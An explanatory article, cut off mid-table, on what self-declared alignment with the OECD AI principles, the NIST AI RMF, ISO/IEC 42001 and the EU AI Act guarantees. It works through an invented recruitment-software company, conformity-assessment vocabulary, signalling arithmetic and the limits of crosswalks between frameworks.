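# Self-declared conformity with several AI principle frameworks, and what it guarantees

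## What does an organisation claim when it says it follows AI principles?

A self-declaration is an organisation's own statement, not confirmed by any outside body, that it or one of its systems meets a named text. AI companies put such statements on their websites and in sales documents, public bodies in strategies, and researchers in papers. The usual wording is that a system is "aligned with" several texts at once, such as a list of ethical principles, an American guide to managing risk, an international standard and a European law. These texts were written by different bodies for different audiences, and only some contain requirements in the strict sense.

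Pellworth, an invented company, sells software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants for an employer. The company claims on its product page, "Our AI is aligned with the OECD AI Principles, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act." This may reassure an employer considering the software, as well as an applicant who came 140th out of 200 and wants to know whether the ranking was fair.

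### Four kinds of text

The oldest text on Pellworth's list is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted in May 2019 and revised in 2023 and 2024. It contains five principles, on inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. Each sets out what people "should" do. For instance, those who run AI systems should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". The text mainly addresses states, which make a political but not legally binding commitment when they sign up. The OECD Council also calls on all "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, to put the five principles into practice. Pellworth is an AI actor and can try to follow them. The second half of the document, on national policy and international co-operation,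 contains nothing for a company to carry out, and AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the whole document as applying primarily to government. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, from 2021, is a similar text that mainly addresses states and does not bind them.

Voluntary frameworks come closer to daily work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023 under a mandate from Congress, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2023) reported. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" means building a culture of risk management, "Map" means identifying risks, "Measure" means assessing and tracking them, and "Manage" means deciding which risks to act on and then doing so. On its *AI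 Risk Management Framework* page, NIST says the framework is intended for voluntary use and that version 1.0 is being revised. A White House order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", as Dickey reported in *AI by any other name?*, but the framework keeps its old name even on NIST's renamed topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017). The G7 countries' Hiroshima code of conduct, also voluntary, recommends eleven "actions" to developers of the most advanced AI systems, a group that is unlikely to include Pellworth.

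ISO/IEC 42001 is a certifiable standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023. As a management system standard, it covers how an organisation sets policies, assigns duties and reviews results, rather than how a product performs. To meet it, an organisation must, among other things, adopt an AI policy, set objectives that fit the policy, and assess and treat its AI risks. Using the standard is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to meet it takes on its requirements, which are worded with "shall" instead of the "should" used for recommendations.

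The EU AI Act is binding law, in force since 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk and sets detailed requirements for high-risk ones, which include recruitment software. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Pellworth is a provider. A company either fulfils or breaks a legal duty that applies to it, so "aligned" is an odd word to use about a law.

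| Text | Issuer and date | What it addresses | Contains requirements? | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | OECD, May 2019; revised 2023 and 2024 | States first, then all AI actors | No, recommendations | Anyone may compare; no certification |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO, November 2021 | Mainly states | No, recommendations | States report to UNESCO; no certification |
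| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, January 2023 | Organisations | No, suggested outcomes and actions | The organisation or anyone it invites; NIST certifies nobody |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | G7, October 2023 | Organisations that develop the most advanced AI | No, eleven recommended actions | Organisations report on themselves |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, December 2023 | Organisations, through their management system | Yes, for those who choose to claim it | The organisation, a customer or a certification body |
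| EU AI Act | European Union, June 2024 | Products, and the organisations that provide or use them | Yes, binding | The provider or, for some systems, an independent assessor designated by a member state; public authorities |

The law firm Freshfields points out in *EU AI Act unpacked #12* (2024) that the OECD principles, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 do not sort AI into risk categories as the Act does. This matters for a product like Pellworth's, because a company that sold a spam filter could name the same three texts in the same words.

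### From "supports" to "is presumed to conform"

The verb an organisation uses in its claim matters as much as the frameworks it lists. Five wordings are common, and they can be roughly ranked by how much the organisation commits to, although no standards body has issued such a ranking.

A company that says it "supports" a set of AI principles is expressing an attitude towards them. This claim is nearly impossible to refute, because a company can support the OECD principles without changing anything in its software.

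"Is aligned with" goes further, since it asserts some likeness between what the company does and what the text recommends. It doesn't specify how close the likeness is or which parts of the text it covers. Pellworth could make this claim about the NIST framework after comparing its practice with every line, or after somebody in marketing had read the four headings and thought they described the company. The international vocabulary for this field, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), numbered ISO/IEC 17000, has no entry for "alignment", so a reader cannot look up what the company has committed itself to.

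An organisation that says it "conforms to" a text claims to fulfil every requirement specified in it, so a single unfulfilled requirement makes the claim false. An organisation can therefore conform only to a text that has requirements. ISO/IEC define a specified requirement very broadly, as a "need or expectation that is stated", which may be detailed or general. On a generous reading, this would include the OECD's "should" sentences. But ISO's *Conformity assessment for standards writers* gives drafters stricter guidance: requirements should be clear, direct and precise, so that everyone interprets them the same way. The OECD's principles were meant to be flexible, so a claim to conform to them in this stricter sense would be hard to justify.

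"Is certified to" means that an independent body has examined the organisation's claim and vouches for the result. ISO does not certify companies itself but refers them to external certification bodies. The NIST framework has no official certificate. Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, warns that anyone advertising "NIST AI RMF certification" is referring to private training certificates. Pellworth could therefore seek certification to only one of the three voluntary texts on its page, ISO/IEC 42001.

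"Is presumed to conform" is a legal phrase. Under EU law, a product that meets certain European standards counts as meeting the legal requirements those standards cover, until someone shows otherwise. Only standards cited in the EU's Official Journal have this effect, as the Irish catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2010) notes. The phrase comes last in the order because of its legal consequences, not because it implies stricter checking. A company may gain the presumption through its own checks, whereas a certified company has been assessed by an outside body.

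### Who did the checking

ISO/IEC distinguish three kinds of assessment by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed. In first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the product, or is itself under assessment, does the checking. In second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest does it, such as a large employer that sends its own staff to examine Pellworth's software before signing a contract. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

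If Pellworth hires a consultant to audit it, and the consultant acts on Pellworth's behalf and under its control, the audit is still first-party. The words "externally reviewed" on a web page can therefore describe an assessment that counts as the company's own under the vocabulary. A regulator that acts to protect consumers, however, is among the vocabulary's examples of second parties, because it represents users' interests.

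First-party assessment is a recognised part of this system. ISO's neutrality principle requires drafters to write standards so that a supplier, a customer or an independent body could each assess conformity. There are good reasons to include the supplier, since Pellworth has the training data, the test results and the engineers, and an outsider would need weeks to learn what those engineers already know. But Pellworth also has the strongest motive to interpret its results favourably, and it is hard for an outsider to tell whether that motive or its knowledge shaped its conclusion.

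A formal declaration is meant to keep that motive in check by requiring certain steps first. In ISO/IEC vocabulary, a declaration is a first-party attestation, and attestation is the last step in a sequence. Someone gathers evidence, someone reviews it, and someone decides whether it demonstrates that the requirements are fulfilled. Only then does the organisation issue a statement, which by itself gives no contractual or other legal guarantee. In everyday use, "self-declaration" also covers statements that went through none of these steps.

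### What a formal declaration contains

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17050-1, *Conformity assessment* (2004), sets general requirements for declarations of this kind in any sector, which it calls supplier's declarations of conformity. ISO confirmed the standard as current in October 2025. A declaration is meant to give assurance that an identified object meets identified requirements and to make clear who is responsible for that conformity. The standard's drafters rejected the term "self-certification" because readers might confuse it with certification by certification bodies.

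A declaration of conformity has an identification number and gives the issuer's name and contact details. It describes the object, which may be a product, a process, a management system, a person or a body. It states that the object conforms to the listed standards or other requirements, and notes any limits on the declaration's validity. It also includes a date, a place, and the signature and function of an authorised person. The guide that preceded the standard, from ISO/IEC (1996), already called for the supplier, the object, the exact documents, a date and a signature.

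The issuer must base the declaration on the results of testing, measurement, auditing, inspection or a similar activity, whoever carried it out. ISO/IEC recommend that someone other than the signatory review those results. The second part of the standard, ISO/IEC 17050-2, covers documents that can support the declaration. The issuer also needs procedures for re-examining the declaration when the object or the requirements change, and it must withdraw a declaration that no longer holds.

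Pellworth's sentence has few of these elements. The web address identifies the issuer, and the four texts are named. The object is "our AI", which might mean the ranking model, every product the company sells, or the company's way of working. On the UK government's model form for manufacturers, *Declaration of Conformity*, the manufacturer gives a type, batch or serial number, or something else that identifies the product. Software changes more often than most manufactured goods, so a declaration about it should at least give a version number. Pellworth's sentence is unsigned, refers to no test or audit, offers no documents, and uses the word "aligned" instead of stating conformity.

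The missing date matters because readers can't tell which version of a framework the page refers to. When a standard cites another document without giving its version, the convention ISO describes is that the latest version applies. Suppose Pellworth wrote its page in 2023 and has not changed it since. In 2024 the OECD added a passage saying that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. Under the convention, Pellworth's page now covers that passage too, even if nobody at the company has read it. If the page refers to the older text instead, a reader can't know that. The same problem will arise with the NIST framework when its revision appears.

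An organisation can publish a declaration on its website. ISO/IEC allow electronic form, and even a catalogue, an invoice or a user manual is acceptable. If Pellworth had done the work needed to support a complete declaration, it could publish one on the same page, at least for ISO/IEC 42001.

### What a reader might take it to guarantee

Different readers will hear different promises in Pellworth's sentence, and at least four are plausible.

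The most modest claim is that Pellworth intends to treat applicants fairly and to be open about how its software works. The OECD principles are mostly about aims of this sort. Pellworth's statement is some evidence of this intention, since the company has at least chosen to associate itself publicly with the principles, and customers or journalists can hold it to them.

An employer's purchasing department is more likely to interpret the claim as a promise about process. It would expect Pellworth to have someone responsible for the risk of bias, to run tests on a schedule, and to keep records of what it found and what it did about it. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 deal with such routines. The department can check whether Pellworth has them by asking for its latest risk assessment.

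The applicant in 140th place wants to know whether the software ranks people accurately and whether it pushes women or older applicants down the list. Neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets an acceptable error rate for ranking software or a permitted gap between groups. A company with exemplary management routines can still sell software that ranks people poorly, for instance because its training data came from employers who had hired unfairly. Good routines make it more likely that someone notices the problem, but they don't guarantee an accurate or fair ranking.

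Finally, a reader may conclude that Pellworth complies with the law. For that, the company would have to meet the duties of a provider. *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability (for Low-Capacity Actors)* (Finch and Butt, 2025) lists among these risk management, data governance, human oversight, robustness, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and registration in an EU database. Some of these duties concern the product and others the organisation. The provider must also draw up an EU declaration of conformity, a legal document with prescribed contents that a line on a product page cannot replace. The other three frameworks named on the page do not establish compliance either. Freshfields advise that voluntary frameworks can be a helpful start on some of the Act's obligations but will often not be enough for compliance, so an employer who is worried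 about the Act should ask Pellworth for the documents it requires.

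## Does naming several frameworks give more assurance than naming one?

An employer who sees four texts named on Pellworth's product page may feel more reassured than if there were only one. This could make sense if an extra text commits the company to something the others leave out, or gives the reader another reason to believe that the software is sound. Longer lists do sometimes widen the commitment. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, has management requirements that the OECD principles lack. But a wider commitment is also harder to meet, since Pellworth can't be more likely to satisfy all four texts than to satisfy the most demanding one. A longer list makes the company more believable only if each declaration is evidence for the others, which requires them to be at least partly independent.

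### Agreement on words, disagreement on meaning

Several teams have collected AI principles and counted what they have in common. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 84 sets of principles or guidelines from link collections, Google results and the reference lists of documents they had already found. They coded the texts by hand and grouped the results into eleven principles. No principle appears in all 84 documents. Transparency appears in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

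*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) sorts 47 principles from 36 documents into eight themes. Fairness appears in every document, and privacy and accountability in 97%. The largest of these comparisons, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), covers 200 documents from 37 countries, gathered mostly through two public inventories. Team members each coded a share of the documents, and one of them reviewed the whole set. They identified 17 principles, and the most common were much the same as in the earlier studies.

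*Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026) covers 54 declarations, 45 of them national and nine from international actors such as the OECD and the G7. A single researcher recorded which principles each declaration lists. The abstract reports "universal adoption" of fairness, accountability, privacy and societal well-being. This seems to mean that the principles appear in every world region, not in every declaration, because only 63% of the European declarations list accountability and 50% list privacy.

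Some of the agreement comes from how researchers group the texts. Jobin and colleagues' "justice and fairness" category includes calls to remove bias from data, let people challenge a decision, and give everyone access to AI. A company could do any one of these and neglect the other two. One of Corrêa and colleagues' 17 principles covers both a person's freedom to decide and a country's technological self-sufficiency. Comparing 200 documents requires broad categories, but they make the documents look more alike than they are.

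Jobin and colleagues found that documents that use the same word differ on what it means, why it matters, whom it applies to and how to put it into practice. Responsibility falls on developers in some texts and on "institutions" or "industry" in others, and the texts also differ on whether an AI system could itself be accountable. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of fairness, which in one policy paper means that AI provides opportunities for all, while in a set of principles from New Zealand it means that AI systems do not unjustly harm. They also cite an example from Fjeld and colleagues about privacy. A 2018 Chinese white paper accepts that AI may gather more information about people than they consented to, while an Indian strategy paper calls for people to know enough to give real consent.

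The documents diverge further on implementation. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly propose audits to achieve transparency, while companies tend to propose technical solutions. Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected, only 2% offer practical tools, such as a self-assessment survey or a method for reducing bias in a model, and only 4.5% propose binding rules.

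Principles can also conflict, and few frameworks rank them. Jobin and colleagues note that larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias but leave people with less control over their data. To find out whether its software ranks women lower than men, Pellworth would need to know which applicants are women, but a strict reading of privacy would rule out asking. A company that says it is aligned with both fairness and privacy has not disclosed how it handled this conflict.

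### Common ancestors

The overlap in wording is weaker evidence that the principles are right because their drafters largely did not arrive at them separately. A month after the OECD adopted its principles, the G20, a forum of major economies, adopted AI principles drawn from them. *Ethics Without Teeth?* notes that a US executive order of October 2023 contains eight guiding principles that mirror the OECD's.

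The borrowing is clearest in the definitions. The OECD calls an AI system "machine-based", while ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, uses "engineered system", as Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* points out. The definition in NIST's framework begins with "an engineered or machine-based system", and NIST marks it as adapted from both texts. The EU AI Act closely follows the OECD's wording as revised in 2023. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces most definitions in regulation and standards to a few sources, chiefly the OECD's work and a well-known textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. According to the paper, this has helped countries harmonise their rules but has also spread the ambiguities of the original definitions. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) arranges legal definitions of AI by lineage, with one line starting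 from the OECD Recommendation.

A shared definition doesn't prove that two texts share values, but the frameworks' principles are also historically related. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), which contains one of the influential early lists, found that many AI initiatives had converged on principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. According to *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019), the OECD and the European Commission's expert group on AI then endorsed this finding.

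The comparative studies are also connected to this history. Effy Vayena co-wrote both *AI4People* and the comparison of 84 documents, which includes *AI4People*. That comparison also counts as separate documents three reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, and two versions of the same guidelines from the IEEE, an engineering association. Seventeen of the 84 documents came from following citations, which is a sensible way to find uncatalogued texts but favours texts already connected to each other. *Ethics Without Teeth?* then chose national declarations partly for their prominence in earlier comparisons, including those by Jobin's and Corrêa's teams. The similar results of the four studies are therefore weaker confirmation than similar results from four independent samples would have been.

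Sharing wording doesn't make the frameworks worse. It saves companies work, and a crosswalk, which links related parts of different frameworks, would be hard to draw up without it. But if Pellworth satisfies the OECD's sentence on transparency, it can probably claim alignment with the transparency sentences in several other frameworks without doing anything more.

### What one more declaration is worth

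Suppose an employer is choosing among 1,000 sellers of ranking software, including an invented one called Pellworth. It calls a seller "conforming" if the seller fulfils a fixed list of fairness requirements, and it believes that 300 sellers conform. Its prior, or starting estimate before it reads anything, is therefore a 30% chance that Pellworth conforms.

Most sellers like to sound responsible. Suppose that 95% of the conforming sellers declare alignment with the OECD principles, and so do 80% of the others. That makes 285 conforming sellers and 560 non-conforming ones, or 845 declarations in all. The chance that a seller with a declaration conforms is 285 out of 845, or about 34%. As a formula, with the prior of 0.30:

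0.95 × 0.30 / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 0.34

The declaration has changed the employer's estimate by four percentage points. The size of that change depends on the ratio between the two rates of declaring, 95 to 80, or about 1.19. If the two groups declared at the same rate, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would not change.

Suppose Pellworth adds the UNESCO Recommendation to its page, so that it names five texts. If the declarations are fully dependent, meaning that any seller that declares alignment with one text declares alignment with all five, the same 845 sellers have the longer list and the estimate stays at 34%. If the declarations were independent, a conforming seller would make all five declarations with a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and a non-conforming seller with a probability of about 33%. About half of the sellers with five declarations would then conform.

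| What the employer sees | Conforming sellers (of 300) | Non-conforming sellers (of 700) | Chance that such a seller conforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One declaration | 285 | 560 | 34% |
| Five fully dependent declarations | 285 | 560 | 34% |
| Five independent declarations | 232 | 229 | 50% |
| One passed check | 270 | 140 | 66% |

Real declarations will usually fall between the two extremes. Pellworth's are probably close to full dependence, partly because the five frameworks share a common ancestry, but also because the same company made all five statements in one sentence, from the same knowledge of its software and with the same wish to win customers. The second reason would hold even if the frameworks were unrelated. A further declaration would add much only if it rested on different evidence, or if some new obstacle stopped non-conforming sellers from making it.

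The last row of the table shows a check that 90% of conforming sellers and 20% of the others would pass. For example, the employer might send Pellworth pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the ranks. One pass raises the estimate from 30% to about 66%, an increase that would otherwise take nine independent declarations. An employer with limited time would therefore do better to ask Pellworth for one test result than to look up a sixth framework.

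With these numbers, the employer learns more from a missing declaration than from a declaration. Only 15 conforming sellers make no declaration, compared with 140 non-conforming ones, so a seller without one has about a 10% chance of conforming. This gives every seller a reason to post a declaration on its website, and as more non-conforming sellers do so, a declaration becomes weaker evidence of conformity.

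### Why a cheap statement carries little information

If only 20% of non-conforming sellers declared alignment, a single declaration would give slightly more assurance than the check. The value of a declaration therefore depends heavily on what would keep such sellers from making one. The economist Michael Spence gave the classic answer in his 1973 model of the job market. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. Spence assumed that studying takes able people less effort. If the higher wage is worth the effort only for able people, only they will study, and employers can learn something about an applicant from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

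The same condition applies to sellers of software. A statement separates conforming from non-conforming sellers if the benefit of being believed is greater than what the statement costs a conforming seller, and smaller than what it costs a non-conforming one. Suppose that being believed wins Pellworth a contract worth €50,000 in profit. A sentence on a web page costs any seller perhaps €500, so all of them will write it. Publishing the results of a bias test for each version of the software might cost €5,000 for a seller whose software already passes, and €200,000 for one that first has to rebuild its model. Only the first seller would find this worthwhile. (These figures are invented too.)

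A costly claim is evidence of conformity only if it costs more for sellers who don't conform. If an industry association charged every member €20,000 for a responsible-AI logo, conforming and non-conforming sellers would both gain by paying, and the logo would only show that a seller could afford it.

Declarations of alignment seldom meet this condition. Mittelstadt observes that signing up to codes without clear and enforceable obligations "costs developers nothing" and can immediately benefit their reputation. A company that has declared alignment with one framework can name another by adding a few words to the same sentence.

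The cost can also come later, when someone finds out that a statement was false. If a non-conforming seller faced a 10% chance of detection and a loss of €600,000, its expected cost would be €60,000, more than the contract is worth, while an honest seller would have little to fear. A buyer could then learn more from the same statement. But the threat of a loss deters false statements only if they are specific enough for someone to show that they are false, and a claim to be "aligned with" a framework rarely is.

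### Mittelstadt's case against relying on principles

Mittelstadt raises a similar doubt by comparing AI with medicine. Medical ethics also relies on a few broad principles, and they have influenced what doctors do. Mittelstadt argues that they work because medicine has four supporting conditions that AI development lacked in 2019.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, at least at some fundamental level, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. Pellworth's customer is the employer, and the applicant in 140th place has no contract with the company. Hospitals also have budgets and drug companies also seek profit, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation keeps those pressures from overriding patients' interests.

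The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847 and has revised it as values changed and scandals came to light. Doctors have drawn on such experience to build a detailed picture of what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable picture, and Mittelstadt describes the codes of the two largest computing associations as short and theoretical. Developers therefore have to rely on words like "fairness", although reasonable people disagree about what fairness requires.

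The third difference is that doctors have ethics committees, licensing boards and earlier cases to help them turn a principle into a decision, while AI developers have few proven ways of doing this in a commercial setting. Each step from principle to decision also needs its own justification. People who agree that ranking software should be fair may still disagree with Pellworth's decision to compare, say, the average ranks of men and women instead of the share of each who reach the top ten.

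Finally, doctors are held to account. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional association can carry on working. This premise has the most direct evidence. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of the Association for Computing Machinery had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. In a meta-analysis of codes of conduct, the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

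Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on principles can't guarantee ethical AI, and that it may hide deep disagreements until someone tries to apply the principles. The argument depends on the state of regulation, and its premise about accountability is weaker for Pellworth now that the EU AI Act is in force than it was in 2019. Mittelstadt allowed for this, writing that a principled approach could count as successful if it led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards the people affected. The Act imposes some such duties, but it doesn't require Pellworth to put an applicant's interests before its customer's, the way a doctor must put a patient's interests first.

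Defenders of principles can accept most of this and still think principles are worth having. Principles give engineers, lawyers and customers a shared vocabulary, and Mittelstadt agrees that a common language helped medicine identify bad practice. They can also give employees leverage. An engineer at Pellworth who wants to delay a release until someone has tested it for bias can point to the principles on the company's website. How much this helps depends on the firm. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, examined governance documents, public statements and reports on Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and concluded that ethical oversight can lose its authority under competitive pressure even where the formal structures remain. Four cases can't show how common this is, but they suggest that the company might refuse the engineer's request.

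Principles also give outsiders a standard for judging a company. This part of the defence connects with Spence's point about cost, since a company that has publicly committed to principles has more to lose when it falls short. The applicant in 140th place could write to Pellworth, quote the OECD's phrase about "meaningful information", and ask why the software ranked 139 people higher. The company would find it awkward to refuse, but it could reply with two general paragraphs about machine learning, and the principle does not specify whether that would be enough.

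## What does a crosswalk between two frameworks prove?

Pellworth could try to support its claim by showing a customer a crosswalk, a table with the ISO/IEC 42001 controls it follows on the left and articles of the EU AI Act on the right. It could then argue that a company that does everything on the left has mostly done what is on the right. Consultants, software vendors and governments publish such tables. The argument works only for some kinds of link between the columns, and most of the tables don't specify the kind.

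### Four ways to link two texts

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method for mapping links between documents in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents and expect it to work for other content too. None of their examples concerns AI, so applying the method to AI frameworks goes beyond the uses they demonstrate.

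The method has four styles of mapping. A concept crosswalk is the simplest and records only that two items are related. A supportive mapping records how one item helps achieve another, for instance as a prerequisite, a necessary part, or one of several possible ways. A set theory mapping compares what the two items contain. A structural mapping records which items belong under which heading, usually within one document, as when NIST's AI framework places subcategory MAP 3.5 under category MAP 3.

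Scarfone and colleagues note that many existing mappings don't describe the relationship between the items they link. If a table links a standard's control on identity governance to NIST's control on account management, a user still has to read both texts to learn whether the two are equivalent, one is a prerequisite for the other, or they merely overlap. A plain crosswalk therefore shows Pellworth where to look in the second text, but not whether the company has met any requirement there.

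A set theory mapping gives a user more information, because the mapper chooses one of five relations between two items ("subset of", "intersects with", "equal", "superset of" or "no relationship") and one of three rationales. A syntactic rationale compares the items' wording, a semantic one their meaning, and a functional one the results of putting them into practice.

The relation between two statements in a crosswalk can depend on the rationale for comparing them, such as wording (syntactic) or meaning (semantic). Two NIST frameworks contain almost the same sentence about managing identities and credentials, except that one has "users" where the other has "individuals". The sentences intersect syntactically, but they are semantically equal if both words refer to the same people.

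### When conformity carries over

Suppose Pellworth fulfils every requirement in text A, and a customer wants to know whether it also conforms to text B. Meeting A guarantees conformity with B if and only if A covers every requirement in B, because a company could fulfil all of A and still fail a requirement that only B contains. A stricter requirement covers a looser one, so a company that tests its software for bias every month has also met a requirement to test it every quarter.

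The table applies this rule to the five relations.

| Relation of A to B | What it means | Does meeting A satisfy B? |
|---|---|---|
| Subset of | B contains everything in A, and more | Only in part |
| Intersects with | A and B overlap, but each has content the other lacks | Only in part |
| Equal | A and B have the same content, perhaps in different words | Yes |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B, and more | Yes |
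| No relationship | A and B have no content in common | No |

The direction of a subset relation is easy to get wrong. "Our controls are a subset of the Act's requirements" means that the Act requires more than the company's controls cover, though it may sound reassuring to a customer.

Even when a crosswalk marks two requirements as "equal", meeting one does not prove that the other is met if they apply to different things. ISO/IEC 42001 covers data quality for the organisation, while the AI Act covers it for each high-risk system. Pellworth could have a sound company-wide data policy and still have trained one version of its ranking model on data that falls short of the Act's Article 10. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) argues that crosswalks between single controls tend to hide such differences, and that some are misleading as a result.

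Overlap also doesn't carry across a third text. Take three short texts with two requirements each:

A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3}, C = {3, 4}

Frameworks A and C can each overlap with B but have no requirements in common. Suppose A requires a company to log every ranking and appoint an employee to review the rankings. B requires the company to appoint that reviewer and train them, and C requires it to train the reviewer and tell applicants how to appeal. A company that meets A may have done neither of the things C requires. However, if A contains everything in B, and B contains everything in C, then A contains everything in C, as long as the mappers used the same rationale and had the same object in mind throughout.

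NIST's online catalogue of cybersecurity mappings has a tool that generates indirect links. If two documents each contain an item linked to the same item in a NIST publication, the tool lists those two items as potentially related. Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024), in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*, warn that an organisation that implements one of the two items has not necessarily implemented the other, even where the label is "equal". They recommend the indirect links only as an aid to the user's own analysis.

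Some compliance software acts on such links automatically. In *The Amplifier Effect*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) describe two EU-funded platforms, including their own work, that help small firms assess themselves against cybersecurity rules. When a user answers one question, the software copies the answer and the supporting evidence to every question linked to it, directly or through other questions.

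In their example, three links join four questions in a chain. The first is whether a firm's risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and the last is whether its products go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A firm could truthfully answer yes to the first and no to the last, for instance if its assessment found a vulnerability that nobody has fixed, but the software would record yes to both.

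Kekatos and colleagues estimate that one answer can produce roughly 1 + k × (F − 1) compliance claims, where F is the number of frameworks and k is the average number of links per question. With four frameworks and three links per question, one answer produces ten claims. The formula gives an upper limit, and they have not measured how often users accept a copied answer that is wrong. They recommend that the software ask for confirmation before it copies an answer from a non-mandatory question to a mandatory one, or overwrites an earlier answer.

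### What "75% mapped" means

Suppose Pellworth compares its current controls with a target text that has 20 requirements. The controls fully cover six of them, partly cover nine, and don't address the other five. Pellworth could announce that it has mapped 75% of the target, since its controls link to 15 requirements. But they fully meet only six, or 30%. Each of the nine partly covered requirements still needs further work, such as getting a signature or rebuilding a model. Conformity requires meeting all 20, so neither percentage would justify claiming it.

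Some crosswalk percentages don't measure coverage of the target framework. The Art of Service, a compliance vendor, says on its website that a company that complies with the EU AI Act "already" covers 98% of ISO/IEC 42001. The vendor divided the Act into 43 controls, and 42 of them are linked to something in the standard. The 98% is therefore the share of the Act's controls that have a link, not the share of the standard's requirements that a company has met. If all 43 controls were linked to a single requirement in the standard, the same method would give 100%.

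### Human oversight at Pellworth

All four texts on Pellworth's product page touch on human oversight, so a crosswalk would probably have a row for it. The OECD principles recommend safeguards suited to the context, such as a capacity for human agency and oversight. MAP 3.5, the most direct match in the NIST framework, describes an outcome in which the organisation has defined, assessed and documented its processes for human oversight.

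A crosswalk on NIST's website links MAP 3.5, which covers human oversight, to three ISO/IEC 42001 controls. The controls cover processes for responsible design and development, technical documentation, and information for users, and none of their titles mentions oversight.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers the product itself, requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, guard against trusting it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. According to Dhiman, the high-risk requirements apply to employment software from 2 December 2027, after the EU postponed them in 2026.

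Pellworth's manual describes a process in which a recruiter reviews every ranking before the employer rejects anyone, and once a year the company checks that recruiters have signed off on the rankings. The company can therefore reasonably claim to meet MAP 3.5. But the recruiter's screen lists 200 names in order without giving reasons for the ranking or letting the recruiter change it. Pellworth meets MAP 3.5 but not Article 14, and would have to change its software to meet Article 14.

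These are plausible labels for the links, using the functional rationale:

| From | To | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD passage | MAP 3.5 | Intersects with | A system can allow oversight without any documented process, and the reverse |
| MAP 3.5 | ISO/IEC 42001 controls | Intersects with | Both involve documented processes, but the controls cover design and documentation generally |
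| MAP 3.5 | Article 14 | Intersects with | A company can document its oversight processes without designing the product to support them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 controls | Article 14 | Intersects with | Good documentation helps a recruiter interpret a ranking but doesn't provide a way to reverse it |
| Article 14 | OECD passage | Superset of, arguably | A system that people can effectively oversee has the capacity the OECD recommends |

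Only one link lets conformity with one text count as conformity with the other, and it runs from the law to the principle, the opposite of what Pellworth needs. Even that link's label is debatable. The OECD passage also mentions intentional misuse, while Article 14 refers to misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee, so another mapper might choose "intersects with". A mapper who looked only at the wording would miss most of these differences, because MAP 3.5 and the heading of Article 14 both contain the words "human oversight". The Act's Article 17, on quality management systems, is closer in topic to ISO/IEC 42001, but that doesn't establish containment either.

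### What published AI crosswalks state

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists crosswalks, which are tables that link its AI framework to other texts. NIST made some, and outside organisations submitted the rest. A listed crosswalk must reflect the NIST framework accurately, but NIST says a listing doesn't imply that either text "comprehensively covers the contents of the other". Keller and colleagues write that using a mapping for NIST's cybersecurity catalogue doesn't demonstrate or certify that an organisation complies with a document, although it can help in that process.

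The table covers four of the crosswalks on NIST's page, along with Dhiman's.

| Texts linked | Who drew the links | Relation types | Separate raters reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and OECD principles, among others (January 2023) | NIST | None | No |
| NIST framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework (October 2023) | NIST and a Singapore government agency | None | No |
| NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Microsoft | None | No |
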